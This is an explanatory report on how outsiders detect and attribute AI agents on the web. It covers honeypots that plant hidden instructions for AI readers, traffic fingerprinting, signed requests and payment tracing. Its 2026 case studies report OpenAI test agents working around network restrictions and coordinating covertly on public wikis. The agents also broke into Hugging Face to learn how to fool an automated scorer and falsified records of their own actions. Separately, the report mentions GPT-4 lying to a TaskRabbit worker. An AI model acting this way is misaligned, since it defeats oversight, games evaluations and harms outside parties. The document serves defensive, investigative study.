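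These figures are weak evidence of how well detection would work on unknown visitors to a live website. To keep their addresses private, the 30 people in Kang and colleagues' study used the researchers' laptop, so software that seemed to recognise human connections may have partly been recognising that laptop. The human visits in Fayolle and colleagues' study came from two laptops. Kang and colleagues also did not test their method on later versions of the agents, and Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change within four months.

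The test in *Proof-of-Agentness* correctly identified all 24 human visits, but with so few visits, the true error rate for people could be as high as 12%. All of the mistakes were between AI agents and ordinary bots. One method mistook 47 of 360 ordinary bot visits (13%) for visits by AI agents.

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tried to identify the model behind an agent from its actions and timing. They recorded 14 models carrying out tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. It scored above 70% for most models and 96% for the easiest to identify, compared with about 7% for guessing. But all the models used the same harness, the software that passes a model's decisions to the browser and reports back what happened. When the researchers switched to a different harness, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. Training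 the classifier on both harnesses brought it back to between 74% and 81%.

The software was also poor at detecting models that were not in its training data. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when the training data included it, but when the researchers left it out, the software did worse than chance at recognising it as new in three of the four sets of tasks. An investigator who encounters an unfamiliar agent may therefore get a confident match with the wrong model. The method also assumes that the visitor is already known to be an agent.

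### Agents that sign their requests

An honest operator can declare its agents so that websites don't have to detect them. The simplest way is to put the agent's name in a header, but anyone can copy a name. Web Bot Auth and similar schemes use a digital signature instead. The operator creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at its own web address. For each request, the agent's software uses the secret key to compute a signature from parts of the request, such as the site's name and an expiry time, and sends it with the request. The website fetches the published key and uses it to check the signature. Someone without the secret key can't produce a valid signature, and a signature copied from one request won't work at a different site or after it has expired.

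A valid digital signature is strong evidence of who operates the agent, unless somebody has stolen the key. It doesn't identify the customer who gave the agent its task. It also doesn't show that the operator is trustworthy, since anyone can publish a key.

Of the six agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested, only ChatGPT Agent identified itself with digital signatures, and these did not always help. Turnstile, a widely used check for bots, still stopped it, probably because of something in its headers. OpenClaw and one version of Claude for Chrome, which sent no signatures, got past every defence in the study.

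A missing digital signature is only weak evidence that a visitor is not an agent. Suppose that 10 of every 100 visits to a site come from agents and that half of those 10 are signed. Five of the 95 unsigned visits then come from agents, so the chance that an unsigned visitor is an agent falls only from 10% to about 5%. A missing signature does not help distinguish people from agents whose operators want to hide them, because neither group signs (the likelihood ratio is 1).

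### Decoy servers

Researchers can use a honeypot to look for undeclared agents. A honeypot is a decoy computer that looks vulnerable and records whatever intruders do. It has no real users, so nobody has much legitimate reason to log in.

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, set up the first large honeypot project for AI agents in 2024. Reworr and Volkov describe the project in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024). They adapted a standard decoy, placed it at ten internet addresses in several countries and gave it sensitive-sounding domain names. They hid instructions in its welcome message, files and replies to commands. One was to run a secret command that included the name of the first US president. An AI agent might read this and comply, while an ordinary attack script would ignore it.

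A curious person might also follow the hidden instruction, so the researchers measured response time as well. In their own tests, AI agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Most ordinary bots were as fast as the agents, so the researchers used timing to rule out people and the hidden instruction to rule out scripts.

In about three months the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight came from possible AI agents. One of the eight often took more than ten seconds between commands, so it was probably a person. The latest figures on the project's public page, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, run to December 2025 and show 16,629,593 attempts and 14 possible agents. Three of the 14 also passed the timing test. Six of the 14 came from two neighbouring addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate agents.

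Eight possible agents among 8.1 million attempts is about one in a million, and at such a low base rate even an excellent test can fail. If a test wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary attempts, which is the overall error rate of Fayolle and colleagues' best method, it would produce about 57,000 false positives, and the eight possible agents would be hard to find among them. On a shopping site where 2% of visits came from agents, about three quarters of the visits the same test flagged would be from agents.

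Palisade's test produced far fewer false positives than that, because it flagged only eight attempts. Its false positive rate during those three months was therefore at most about one in a million, but even that rate could account for all eight flags. In *Hunting for AI Hackers*, one of the two researchers wrote that they still planned to measure the test's accuracy.

The test could also have missed agents. It catches only those that follow a hidden instruction, and developers increasingly train their models not to. Pasquini and colleagues found such instructions unreliable against the newest models, which also treated them as a sign that the server was a trap. The timing limit was based on agents using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and would exclude many of the slower agents in *Proof-of-Agentness*. Missed agents may partly explain why Palisade's rate didn't rise during 2025, when agents were spreading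 quickly. Even if the test caught only one agent in ten, agents would have made only about one in 100,000 attempts.

Pasquini and colleagues use decoys that don't depend on a hidden instruction. One releases fake passwords only to visitors who name their model and write a short note about the work they are doing, as a real company's system might require. In simulated attacks with 15 models, agents often gave several names, but a simple rule for choosing among them identified the right model in 89% of attacks. When no name was believable, software compared the note's style with samples from known models. On the two decoys that collected both kinds of evidence, combining names and style was right at least 90% of the time. Style alone was right in about half of the attacks. A separate decoy identified which of four harnesses an agent was using in 92% of attacks.

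When the researchers told six of the models to give a false name, they did so 92% of the time, and the combined method's accuracy fell to 8% because it accepts any plausible name. Style still identified the right model in 77% of those attacks. All the attackers in these experiments were AI agents, so the results don't show how often the decoys would misclassify a person or a script as an AI agent. Identifying the model also doesn't reveal who operates it.

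### What encrypted traffic gives away

Encryption hides a message's content but not its length. A chatbot usually sends its answer a few letters or words at a time, as the model produces them, so someone watching the connection sees a series of small packets whose sizes and timing depend on the text.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether packet sizes and timing alone can reveal the topic of a conversation with a language model. They asked 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained software to pick out the money-laundering conversations and scored it on a scale that rewards finding those conversations without flagging others. The best score was 98% or more for 13 of the 28 models, and the lowest was 71%.

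They also projected that, for 17 models, the software could find 5% to 20% of the conversations on the chosen topic without any false positives, even if only about one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic. The experiment was too small to establish this. Even if the software had made no mistakes on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false positive rate could be about 1 in 3,900. At that rate, if it found 20% of the real conversations, it could raise about 13 false alarms for each one it found. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about the projection.

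After the problem was reported to them, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random amounts of filler to each packet. On one model, this lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending several words at once helped more on most of the models tested, but no defence removed the leak entirely.

*Whisper Leak* shows how to infer a conversation's topic from network traffic, but not whether an AI agent is involved. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) applies the same idea to identifying agents. Agents use tools and exchange images and files as well as text, which gives the traffic between user and agent a recognisable pattern. Canale and Soulis report that the method, AgentPrint, scored 0.866 out of 1 at identifying agents. It analyses traffic on the user's connection to the agent, so a carrier could use it, but the owner of a website the agent visits could not.

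### Shared browsers, harmless bots and privacy

An agent that runs inside a person's own browser uses that person's IP address and sometimes their login cookies. The agent and the person may take turns on the same page. A website that blocks the address therefore blocks both, and an investigator who attributes everything in the log to the agent may blame it for something the person did.

Ordinary programs can also behave much like agents. Canale and Soulis tested this on a computer they controlled, using pairs of programs that did the same things, except that only one contacted an AI service. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every program without AI. Their own detector flagged none of them because it also checked which service each program was contacting, which a website owner can't do.

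Most automated traffic is harmless. Fayolle and colleagues cite figures from the network company Cloudflare and the technology company Thales that put bots at 30% to 50% of web traffic, and "bad bots" at about 14%. On those figures, more than half of bot traffic comes from other bots, such as search engine crawlers and uptime monitors. The figures don't show how much traffic comes from AI agents, but many agents do ordinary tasks for their users, such as booking train tickets. Proof that a visitor is an agent is therefore only weak evidence that it is malicious.

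Operators can also imitate other fingerprints, though so far they have often done it badly. Fayolle and colleagues found that the "stealth" settings of some agents made those agents easier to detect. A more careful operator could do better, and might copy a competitor's agent to shift the blame. A match with a known fingerprint is therefore much weaker evidence of the operator's identity than a valid digital signature.

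Better detection would also expose people. AgentPrint can help work out a user's occupation, and a government could use the money-laundering test just as well to find people who ask about protests or abortion. Behaviour on the page, the best clue for recognising agents, also identifies humans. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 people who lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first minute of browsing. Identifying an agent's model can also put its user at risk. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that an attacker can then choose tricks known to work on that model.

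A carrier that searched all its customers' traffic for agents would learn a great deal about people who had done nothing wrong, and if agents were rare in that traffic, most of its flags would probably be false. Investigators intrude less, and usually learn more, when they start with the logs of a website where something has gone wrong and ask the host only about the addresses and times involved.

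## Two 2026 cases of AI agents observed by outsiders

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents left many traces on other people's computers. Some wrote thousands of messages on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, and volunteers used public pages to trace these agents to OpenAI. Others broke into Hugging Face, whose staff had detailed logs of the intrusion but could not tell who was behind it. OpenAI has since acknowledged both cases, and independent researchers have studied its internal records of the break-in, so many of the outsiders' judgements can now be checked.

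### The search that led to DseWiki

After the Hugging Face break-in, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and three other researchers began looking for signs of AI agents elsewhere on the web. They published their findings on 4 September as *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers had no suspicious site to start from, so they asked where an agent could leave a message if its operator let it read the web but not write on it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, quotes their account of putting a version of this question to Kimi K3, a Chinese language model. Its list of suitable software included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. The researchers then used a script to ask for examples of each, and the second wiki program in the output was the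 one DseWiki appears to run on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, says they asked Sol, one of OpenAI's models, instead. If the researchers' own account is right, investigators can guess where agents might go without access to the model that runs them.

Kimi's list reduced the number of places to search, as the blank squares on Baidu's map of Xinjiang had, but it was not evidence that agents had used any particular site. It also limited what the researchers could find, because agents that communicated in some other way would have left no trace on an old wiki.

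Agents' edits were easy to pick out on DseWiki because almost nobody else used it. The 25-year-old wiki had received 20 ordinary edits in ten years. In the week from 16 June 2026, agents made about 13,000, or one every 47 seconds on average, day and night. On Wikipedia, the researchers would have had to separate these from a huge number of human edits. DseWiki also keeps a public history of every edit longer than 64 characters, so the researchers could reconstruct pages that the site's moderator had deleted.

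The history shows that agents began posting lists of links useful for their tasks on 24 May. A moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. On 16 June the agents started writing to one another directly and sharing answers. Three days later, one agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup page with a name beginning with ZZZ so it would last longer. The activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from some edits on 1 and 2 July.

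The agents were taking timed research quizzes, usually with five questions. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, a break of more than 43 minutes, and then about a minute for each remaining question. It could therefore gain a lot from another agent that had already seen the next question.

Published counts of the activity differ. Von Arx and colleagues found about 18,000 posts, and *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports 3,700 self-chosen names. Seetharaman and Satter reported more than 15,000 edits for Reuters. Their figure is lower, probably because it covers only DseWiki and the agents also wrote on other wikis. The published dataset is slightly smaller, with 14,666 edits under 3,103 names, according to TechSpot. None of these figures shows how many agents there were, because one agent can use several names and several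 agents can share a name.

### Clues to the operator

The speed of the edits suggests automation, and the way the messages responded to one another and to the moderator's deletions suggests AI agents. Neither clue helps identify the operator.

The content of the tasks narrows down who was likely running the agents. The researchers told Seetharaman and Satter that an intense focus on technical questions is typical of the tests AI companies use to train and evaluate their models. An ordinary customer would have little reason to set thousands of agents to work on timed quizzes, but several AI companies would have one, and a university or a testing firm might too.

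About half the names, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", suggested a link with OpenAI. Anyone can type a name, and Von Arx and colleagues found that these agents sometimes impersonated the site's moderators. The names are still better evidence than a label meant for the website's owner, because the agents used them to address each other and had no obvious reason to mislead anyone about who ran them. But a customer's agent running on an OpenAI model might also call itself an OpenAI agent.

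Public server logs showed much of the activity coming from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. This is weak evidence that OpenAI ran the agents, because many other organisations also rent machines there. If a developer's agents would show this pattern 60% of the time when the developer was OpenAI and 30% of the time when it was someone else, the likelihood ratio would be only 2. Some requests also came from Amazon's and DigitalOcean's clouds, or through Tor, a network that hides a user's address.

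The most useful evidence came from visitors who wrote nothing. The site publicly logs visitors' addresses, and addresses related to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June. On 26 June there were 33, and that day accounts for 30% of all the activity the researchers attribute to people at OpenAI. At that time, ten weeks before the story became public, hardly anyone had a reason to look at a dormant German wiki.

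However, an OpenAI address does not always belong to an employee. According to OpenAI's documentation, its ChatGPT-User program may fetch a web page when someone asks ChatGPT a question, and its GPTBot crawler collects pages for training models. Both programs give their names in their requests, and OpenAI publishes GPTBot's addresses, so an investigator can exclude much of this traffic. A burst of visits from 33 addresses, four days after thousands of strange edits had stopped, looks much more like staff examining what had happened.

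The drop in activity fits that explanation too. The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, and they stopped the day after the first visit. If the two were unrelated, the stop could have come on any day of the following month, so the chance of it coming the next day would be about 1 in 30. If OpenAI had found the agents and was shutting them down, the chance might be 1 in 2. On those guesses, the timing has a likelihood ratio of 15 in favor of a shutdown. The test could also have ended on its own that day. The edits in July show that whatever happened on 22 June did not stop every agent permanently.

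That ratio compares OpenAI's involvement with a coincidence. It is much less useful for telling whether OpenAI ran the agents itself or a customer ran them on an OpenAI model. If a customer had run them, OpenAI might still have noticed, visited the wiki and closed the customer's account. The names, the visits and the drop would then look much the same, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would make the evidence that OpenAI was the operator seem stronger than it was.

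The messages are the best evidence against the customer theory. On 20 June, an agent posted a way around network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another agent replied that it had worked. The researchers identified the restrictions as OpenAI's own, whereas agents in a customer's software would normally face the customer's restrictions. Outsiders could not inspect OpenAI's test environment to confirm the match, but the match and the quizzes together made an internal test by far the most likely explanation.

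These messages also suggest that OpenAI did not intend its agents to write on the wiki. The agents tried to get around their limits, and an operator that wanted them to write there would not have needed to restrict them. Von Arx likewise told Reuters it was "extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted them to do this".

### What OpenAI acknowledged

Before the findings were published, an OpenAI spokesperson told Seetharaman and Satter that the company could not respond to a report it had not seen, but added that the activity in Germany was unrelated to Hugging Face. This suggested that the company already knew something about the activity. On 5 September OpenAI said that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026), which confirmed that the researchers had named the right operator.

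It is less clear who at OpenAI knew about the agents, and when. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago". The visitor log suggests that some employees knew by 21 June, almost eleven weeks before publication. Both could be true if the news took time to reach senior staff. Mowshowitz calls the episode a cover-up because OpenAI left it out of its 26 August technical report on Hugging Face and a reply to Congress five days later. But addresses in a log can't show whether the people who wrote those documents knew about the wiki. OpenAI denied a separate claim that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

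OpenAI also promised a framework for disclosing such incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the European code of practice OpenAI had signed sets reporting deadlines, but none for this kind of event. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as the first reports under the new framework.

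### Searches of other websites

Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German AI researcher, was among the volunteers who joined the search within hours, Axios reported. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, soon found similar material on at least ten sites. Within about a week of publication, Von Arx's group had listed 23 previously unreported sites with credible signs of agents, though she warned that every estimate was incomplete.

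Volunteers linked the new sites to DseWiki mainly by what the agents had written. Fortune describes text-sharing sites where agents exchanged more than 100 messages, some about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. On the high school teacher's chemistry wiki, agents left links to help one another. A similar task and similar habits are fair evidence that the same kind of agent was involved, especially if the posts predate the DseWiki report, because nobody could have copied its examples before then.

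But most of these finds are still unconfirmed. Few of the sites offered a visitor log like DseWiki's, so the volunteers usually lacked the best evidence of who the operator was. They also could not expect OpenAI to settle the matter by contacting site owners. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said the company had not contacted him.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, could search its own systems. On 5 October it reported several kinds of activity by agents it believed OpenAI had operated (Bot Mutiny, *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis*, 2026). The agents had edited its wikis without approval, almost always in test areas that ordinary readers don't see. They had also made millions of automated requests and had tried and failed to misuse a public note-taking tool. Some had left notes about their tasks, but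 the foundation found no sign that they had used its sites to coordinate, and no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

As a site owner, Wikimedia can examine records that volunteers never see, yet it still said only that it "believes" the agents were OpenAI's, and it complained about the effort that attribution took. Its investigation focused on OpenAI's agents from the start, so it provides little evidence about whether other companies' agents behaved better.

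The foundation said only that the agents' traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of one of its services in May. Bots of all kinds had already increased Wikimedia's bandwidth use by 50% between 2024 and 2025, so a service could have failed that month even without the traffic from OpenAI's agents.

Volunteers probably couldn't have detected the agents' activity on some of the affected sites, because agents that visit a government site without posting on it leave traces only in logs that the public can't read. By early October OpenAI had notified the owners of six Australian government websites that its agents had accessed them, and it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing 50 petabytes of records for other cases.

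### What Hugging Face could and could not tell

Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion without a warning from OpenAI. It uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and several signals together showed that something was wrong. Its staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, and it helped them reconstruct the timeline in hours instead of days.

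The company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and much of its account was correct. It concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack over a weekend, using many short-lived computing environments. It also thought the system resembled software for security research. This was close to the truth, because OpenAI had been testing its agents' ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software.

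Hugging Face could not name the model or the operator. In its disclosure, it described the attacker as someone who had chosen to attack, and did not raise the possibility that an AI company's own test had gone wrong. That was a sensible assumption in July 2026, when security experts had been predicting this kind of attack for some time. But if investigators have not considered the correct explanation, more evidence can make them more confident in a wrong one. Hugging Face avoided this mistake by saying that it did not know which model was responsible.

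OpenAI had the missing information but took longer to put it together. By its own account it made the connection on 20 July, although Willison gives 19 July. It had received several warnings before the attack began on 11 July:

| Date | What people at OpenAI could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 to 26 June | Agents' messages on DseWiki | Visited the site; agent activity dropped sharply on 22 June |
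| 27 June | An alert about unusual network activity | Traced it to agents under test and let the test continue |
| 4 to 6 July | An internal software server failed under the load from agents | Opened a security incident and rebuilt the server |

In hindsight, these warnings all look like signs that OpenAI's agents were exceeding their intended access and helping each other do it. At the time, different staff may have dealt with each warning, and none of the warnings mentioned Hugging Face. OpenAI had far more evidence than any outsider, but that evidence was of little use until someone connected it. Hugging Face's public description of the attack gave OpenAI something specific to compare with its own records, although it is not known whether it prompted the discovery.

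### What the internal records showed

Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, beginning in late July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each recording an agent's actions and written reasoning.

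The number of agents was the biggest surprise. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), an analysis by the security company HiddenLayer, still described the intruder on 31 July as a single agent running on a combination of OpenAI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board inside OpenAI's systems, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. OpenAI had intended to isolate all the agents from one another.

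Outsiders missed this because Hugging Face's logs recorded actions, and 700 agents with shared tools and stolen credentials can produce much the same log as one agent using hundreds of temporary machines. The agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated mostly inside OpenAI, where only the company could read their messages. On DseWiki the agents' conversations were public, so the volunteers could tell at once that they were looking at a group.

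Outsiders also misjudged the motive. HiddenLayer thought the agent was trying to get the solution to its test. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, had assumed the same before she saw the records. The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into software and bring back a hidden string to prove it. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one started looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right string for any task, so they didn't need to steal answers.

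The agents' reasoning shows that they held back from submitting their strings because they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any string they had not obtained in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the agents could have submitted their strings and passed.

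No one could have discovered that mistake from Hugging Face's logs. An agent that wants the answers to a test and one that wants to know how the test is marked will both search for private files about it. The files they searched for were therefore about equally likely under either motive (a likelihood ratio close to 1). HiddenLayer's explanation was the more natural guess, and a careful analyst with the same evidence might well have made it.

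| Question | What outsiders inferred | What internal records showed |
|---|---|---|
| Was an AI agent responsible? | Yes, according to Hugging Face on 16 July | Yes |
| Which model was it? | Hugging Face suggested a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight one | Several OpenAI models, including an unreleased one |
| How many agents took part? | One, according to HiddenLayer | About 700 |
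| What were they after? | The solution to the test, according to HiddenLayer | Mainly information about how the test was scored |

Unlike Hugging Face on 16 July, HiddenLayer knew who operated the agents when it published, because OpenAI had already acknowledged its role. Knowing the operator did not help HiddenLayer count the agents.

The internal investigation also had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential information from the published version, although METR says that any removal important to its conclusions is disclosed in the text. The researchers could not question the unreleased model that was mainly responsible. They also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable.

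The chosen dates also left out most of the DseWiki activity, which had collapsed four days before the first of them. Nobody has published a comparable study of OpenAI's records of the wiki agents. OpenAI's acknowledgement confirms who ran the agents, but outsiders still have to judge the agents' aims mainly from their posts. Von Arx and colleagues say the agents' private reasoning would probably reveal much more about their motives. They think the wiki agents were a separate group from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI says the two cases were unrelated.

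METR found that agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The agents were preparing to fool the automated scorer, not to deceive human investigators. All the cases METR noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out larger falsifications, which would have been harder to spot. For actions that reached Hugging Face, investigators can compare the transcripts with the logs that Hugging Face, a separate company, recorded on different machines.

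## Following the money of AI agents

A payment often has a customer's name attached, unlike anything the volunteers found on DseWiki. If an operator rents computers or buys access to a model, the seller has to charge somebody, and both the seller and the payment company keep a record.

| Purchase | Who can see the payment | What the payment doesn't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computers | Cloud provider, bank, card network | What the machines are doing |
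| Access to a model | Model provider, bank, card network | Whether a person or an agent sends the requests |
| Accounts and phone numbers | Seller, bank, card network | Who uses them afterwards |
| Human labour | Freelance site and its payment company | Whether the client is a person |
| Data and small online services, bought with cryptocurrency | Anyone who reads the blockchain | The names of the buyer and seller |

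Human labour is the least obvious purchase. In a 2023 test of OpenAI's GPT-4, the model got a worker on the errands site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and told the worker it had poor eyesight. Researchers carried out some of the steps. A payment for such a job looks the same as one from any other customer.

Police can get bank and card records with a court order. Other investigators usually have to wait for a leak or a lawsuit, so the payments they can follow themselves are mostly those on a blockchain.

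### How to trace money on a blockchain

A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers copy and check. A typical public blockchain records the time, the amount, and the sending and receiving addresses of each payment. An address works roughly like an account number, and anyone who has its secret key can spend the money held there. People can create as many addresses as they like without giving a name.

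The first step is to group addresses that probably have the same owner. Suppose someone has 3 bitcoins at one address and 4 at another, and wants to pay a seller 5. The payment draws on both addresses, sends 5 to the seller and returns 2 in change to a new address. Spending from both addresses requires both secret keys, so one person probably controls both, and probably the change address too. Repeating this inference over millions of payments can link thousands of addresses.

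The second step is to label the groups. Investigators can pay a small sum to a known exchange or shop and see which group contains the receiving address. That one address is enough to label the whole group. Sarah Meiklejohn and colleagues made 344 such transactions for *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013).

Finally, investigators follow the money from payment to payment until it reaches an exchange that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Most large exchanges have to check their customers' identities, so the police can ask the exchange for a name, but outsiders usually have to stop there.

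Grouping by common spending doesn't work on Ethereum and similar blockchains, where each payment normally comes from a single address. Investigators look instead for addresses that received their first money from the same source. That evidence is weaker, because a company that manages wallets for many customers may fund them all from one account, and it can also be faked. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) describes 20 wallets that one address had funded in identical instalments. Almost all their other apparent funders were scammers, who had sent counterfeit tokens from addresses that closely resembled real ones. An investigator who compared only the first and last few characters would have mistaken these addresses for the real ones.

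### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took nearly $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. Five days later, in the notice *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), the FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor. It listed 51 addresses that had held the money and asked exchanges to block them, but gave no evidence for the attribution.

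Some of the evidence was public. ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator, noticed that money stolen from Bybit had gone to the same address as money stolen a month earlier from another exchange, Phemex. This suggests that the same thieves committed both thefts, though two groups could have used the same money launderer. The shared address is also evidence against North Korea only if somebody has correctly attributed the Phemex theft to it.

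The way the thieves got in is a separate kind of evidence. MSMT, a group of eleven governments that monitors sanctions on North Korea, published its account in October 2025. According to MSMT, the hackers sent malicious code, probably disguised as a job test, to a developer at Safe{Wallet}, a company that supplied Bybit's wallet software. They then altered what Bybit's staff saw on screen, so that staff who thought they were approving a routine transfer handed over control of the wallet. TraderTraitor had used a fake job test to rob the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin in 2024. Much of MSMT's account comes from information that the governments have not published, so outsiders can't fully check it.

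The stolen money moved in public view, and hardly anyone could stop it. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that by 4 March the thieves had turned 83% of it into bitcoin, spread over 6,954 wallets (ForkLog, 2025). He said 77% of the stolen money was still traceable, 20% had "gone dark" and 3% had been frozen. By 21 April, according to ForkLog, about 69% was traceable, 28% had gone dark and 4% was frozen. The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit’s $1.5 Billion Hack* reports that more than $868 million had disappeared.

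Much of the money went into mixers, services that pool many people's coins and pay them out to new addresses. If 100 people each put in one coin, a coin that comes out has a 1% chance of being any particular person's. But if a thief put in 80 of the 100 coins, that chance rises to 80% for the thief, so a very large theft is harder to hide in a small pool. The thieves put 944 bitcoins, worth about $90 million, through Wasabi, which combines several people's spending in one payment. This also defeats the first step of tracing, which usually assumes that coins spent together in one payment belong to one owner.

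MSMT describes the group's usual route in nine steps. The hackers swap what they stole for major cryptocurrencies, mix the funds, move them to bitcoin, store them, and sometimes mix them again. They then move the funds to another blockchain, Tron, exchange them there for a token worth one dollar, and sell the token to private brokers. The brokers pay in ordinary money, often into bank accounts that North Korea controls. An analyst can often follow a move between blockchains by matching amounts and times, but a broker's bank transfer is not on any blockchain.

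MSMT reports that the thieves had cashed out all the Bybit money by September 2025. That can't be entirely true if the roughly $54 million Zhou described as frozen stayed frozen. But although a large share of the money was traceable in March, that clearly did little to help Bybit recover it.

Tracing is much more useful if something slows the money down. In March 2024, probable North Korean IT workers stole $62.5 million from an online game called Munchables. The official route off the game's blockchain took 14 days, and the faster routes carried at most 3 ether at a time. The thieves cashed out only $6,220 and returned the rest the next day. MSMT thinks their trouble moving the money was a likely reason they gave it back.

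### Agents with their own wallets

Some developers now give agents wallets. The most widely used system is x402, which Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, introduced in May 2025. When an agent asks a server for something that costs money, the server replies with a price. The agent's software signs an authorisation and resends the request. A company called a facilitator puts the payment on the blockchain and covers the network fee, and the server delivers. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports that agents use such payments to buy current web data, help from more capable models and security checks on code. The developer funds the wallet in advance, and nobody approves individual purchases.

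Chainalysis, a blockchain tracing company, counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, by the third quarter of 2026, according to Grigera Naón. More than 87% were for less than 10 cents. Other counts cover different blockchains and periods. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers 280 days of payments on Base. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) covers Base and two other blockchains, and Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* (2026) gives an adjusted total. Bitquery counted every payment that uses the same kind of signed authorisation as x402, including payments that were not for x402.

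| Count | Coverage | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Visa | x402, from May 2025 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Bitquery | Five blockchains, August 2026 only | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |

Bitquery's total is so large because 88% of the money went through one contract that moves funds between blockchains and has nothing to do with agents buying things. Similarly, in Ling and colleagues' data, all payments of this kind on Base totaled $772 million, but only $44.1 million of that went through known x402 facilitators.

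Most x402 payments on Base were not trade between independent parties. Ling and colleagues found that in 21% of them, wallets paid themselves or money circulated within a closed group. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, then all stopped within the same two seconds. Another 64% were between wallets that appeared to be linked, usually because they shared a funder. In one such group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which returned 98% of the money to the wallets' original funder.

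Such payments cost the people making them almost nothing, because the facilitator covers the fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million, with facilitators paying the roughly $356,000 in fees. Services also have a reason to inflate their counts, because public rankings list them by number of payments. But some of the linked wallets may belong to a company that manages them for real customers, so Ling and colleagues can only place the value of genuine trade between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts payments from outside any linked group to services in one public catalogue, so it leaves out private sellers.

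The data company Artemis has its own filter for artificial payments. Forkast reports that Artemis estimates about half of all x402 transactions are artificial, while Four Pillars (2026) gives an average of 64% between November 2025 and February 2026. Artemis keeps the filter's details secret so that cheats can't evade it, but this also stops others from checking it.

Hodge, who works for the tracing company TRM Labs, tried to estimate how much of the remaining trade came from AI agents. After he removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.6 million was left. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents. He puts their recent spending at $5,000 to $11,000 a month. Agents almost certainly use computing and model access worth far more than this, but their operators mostly pay for it in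 ordinary ways that the public can't see.

### Who decided to pay

A valid payment shows that someone or something had the wallet's secret key, but not whether a person, a fixed script, an AI agent or a thief decided to pay. If a wallet makes three payments a second all night, no person is approving each one, but either a script or an AI agent could be making them.

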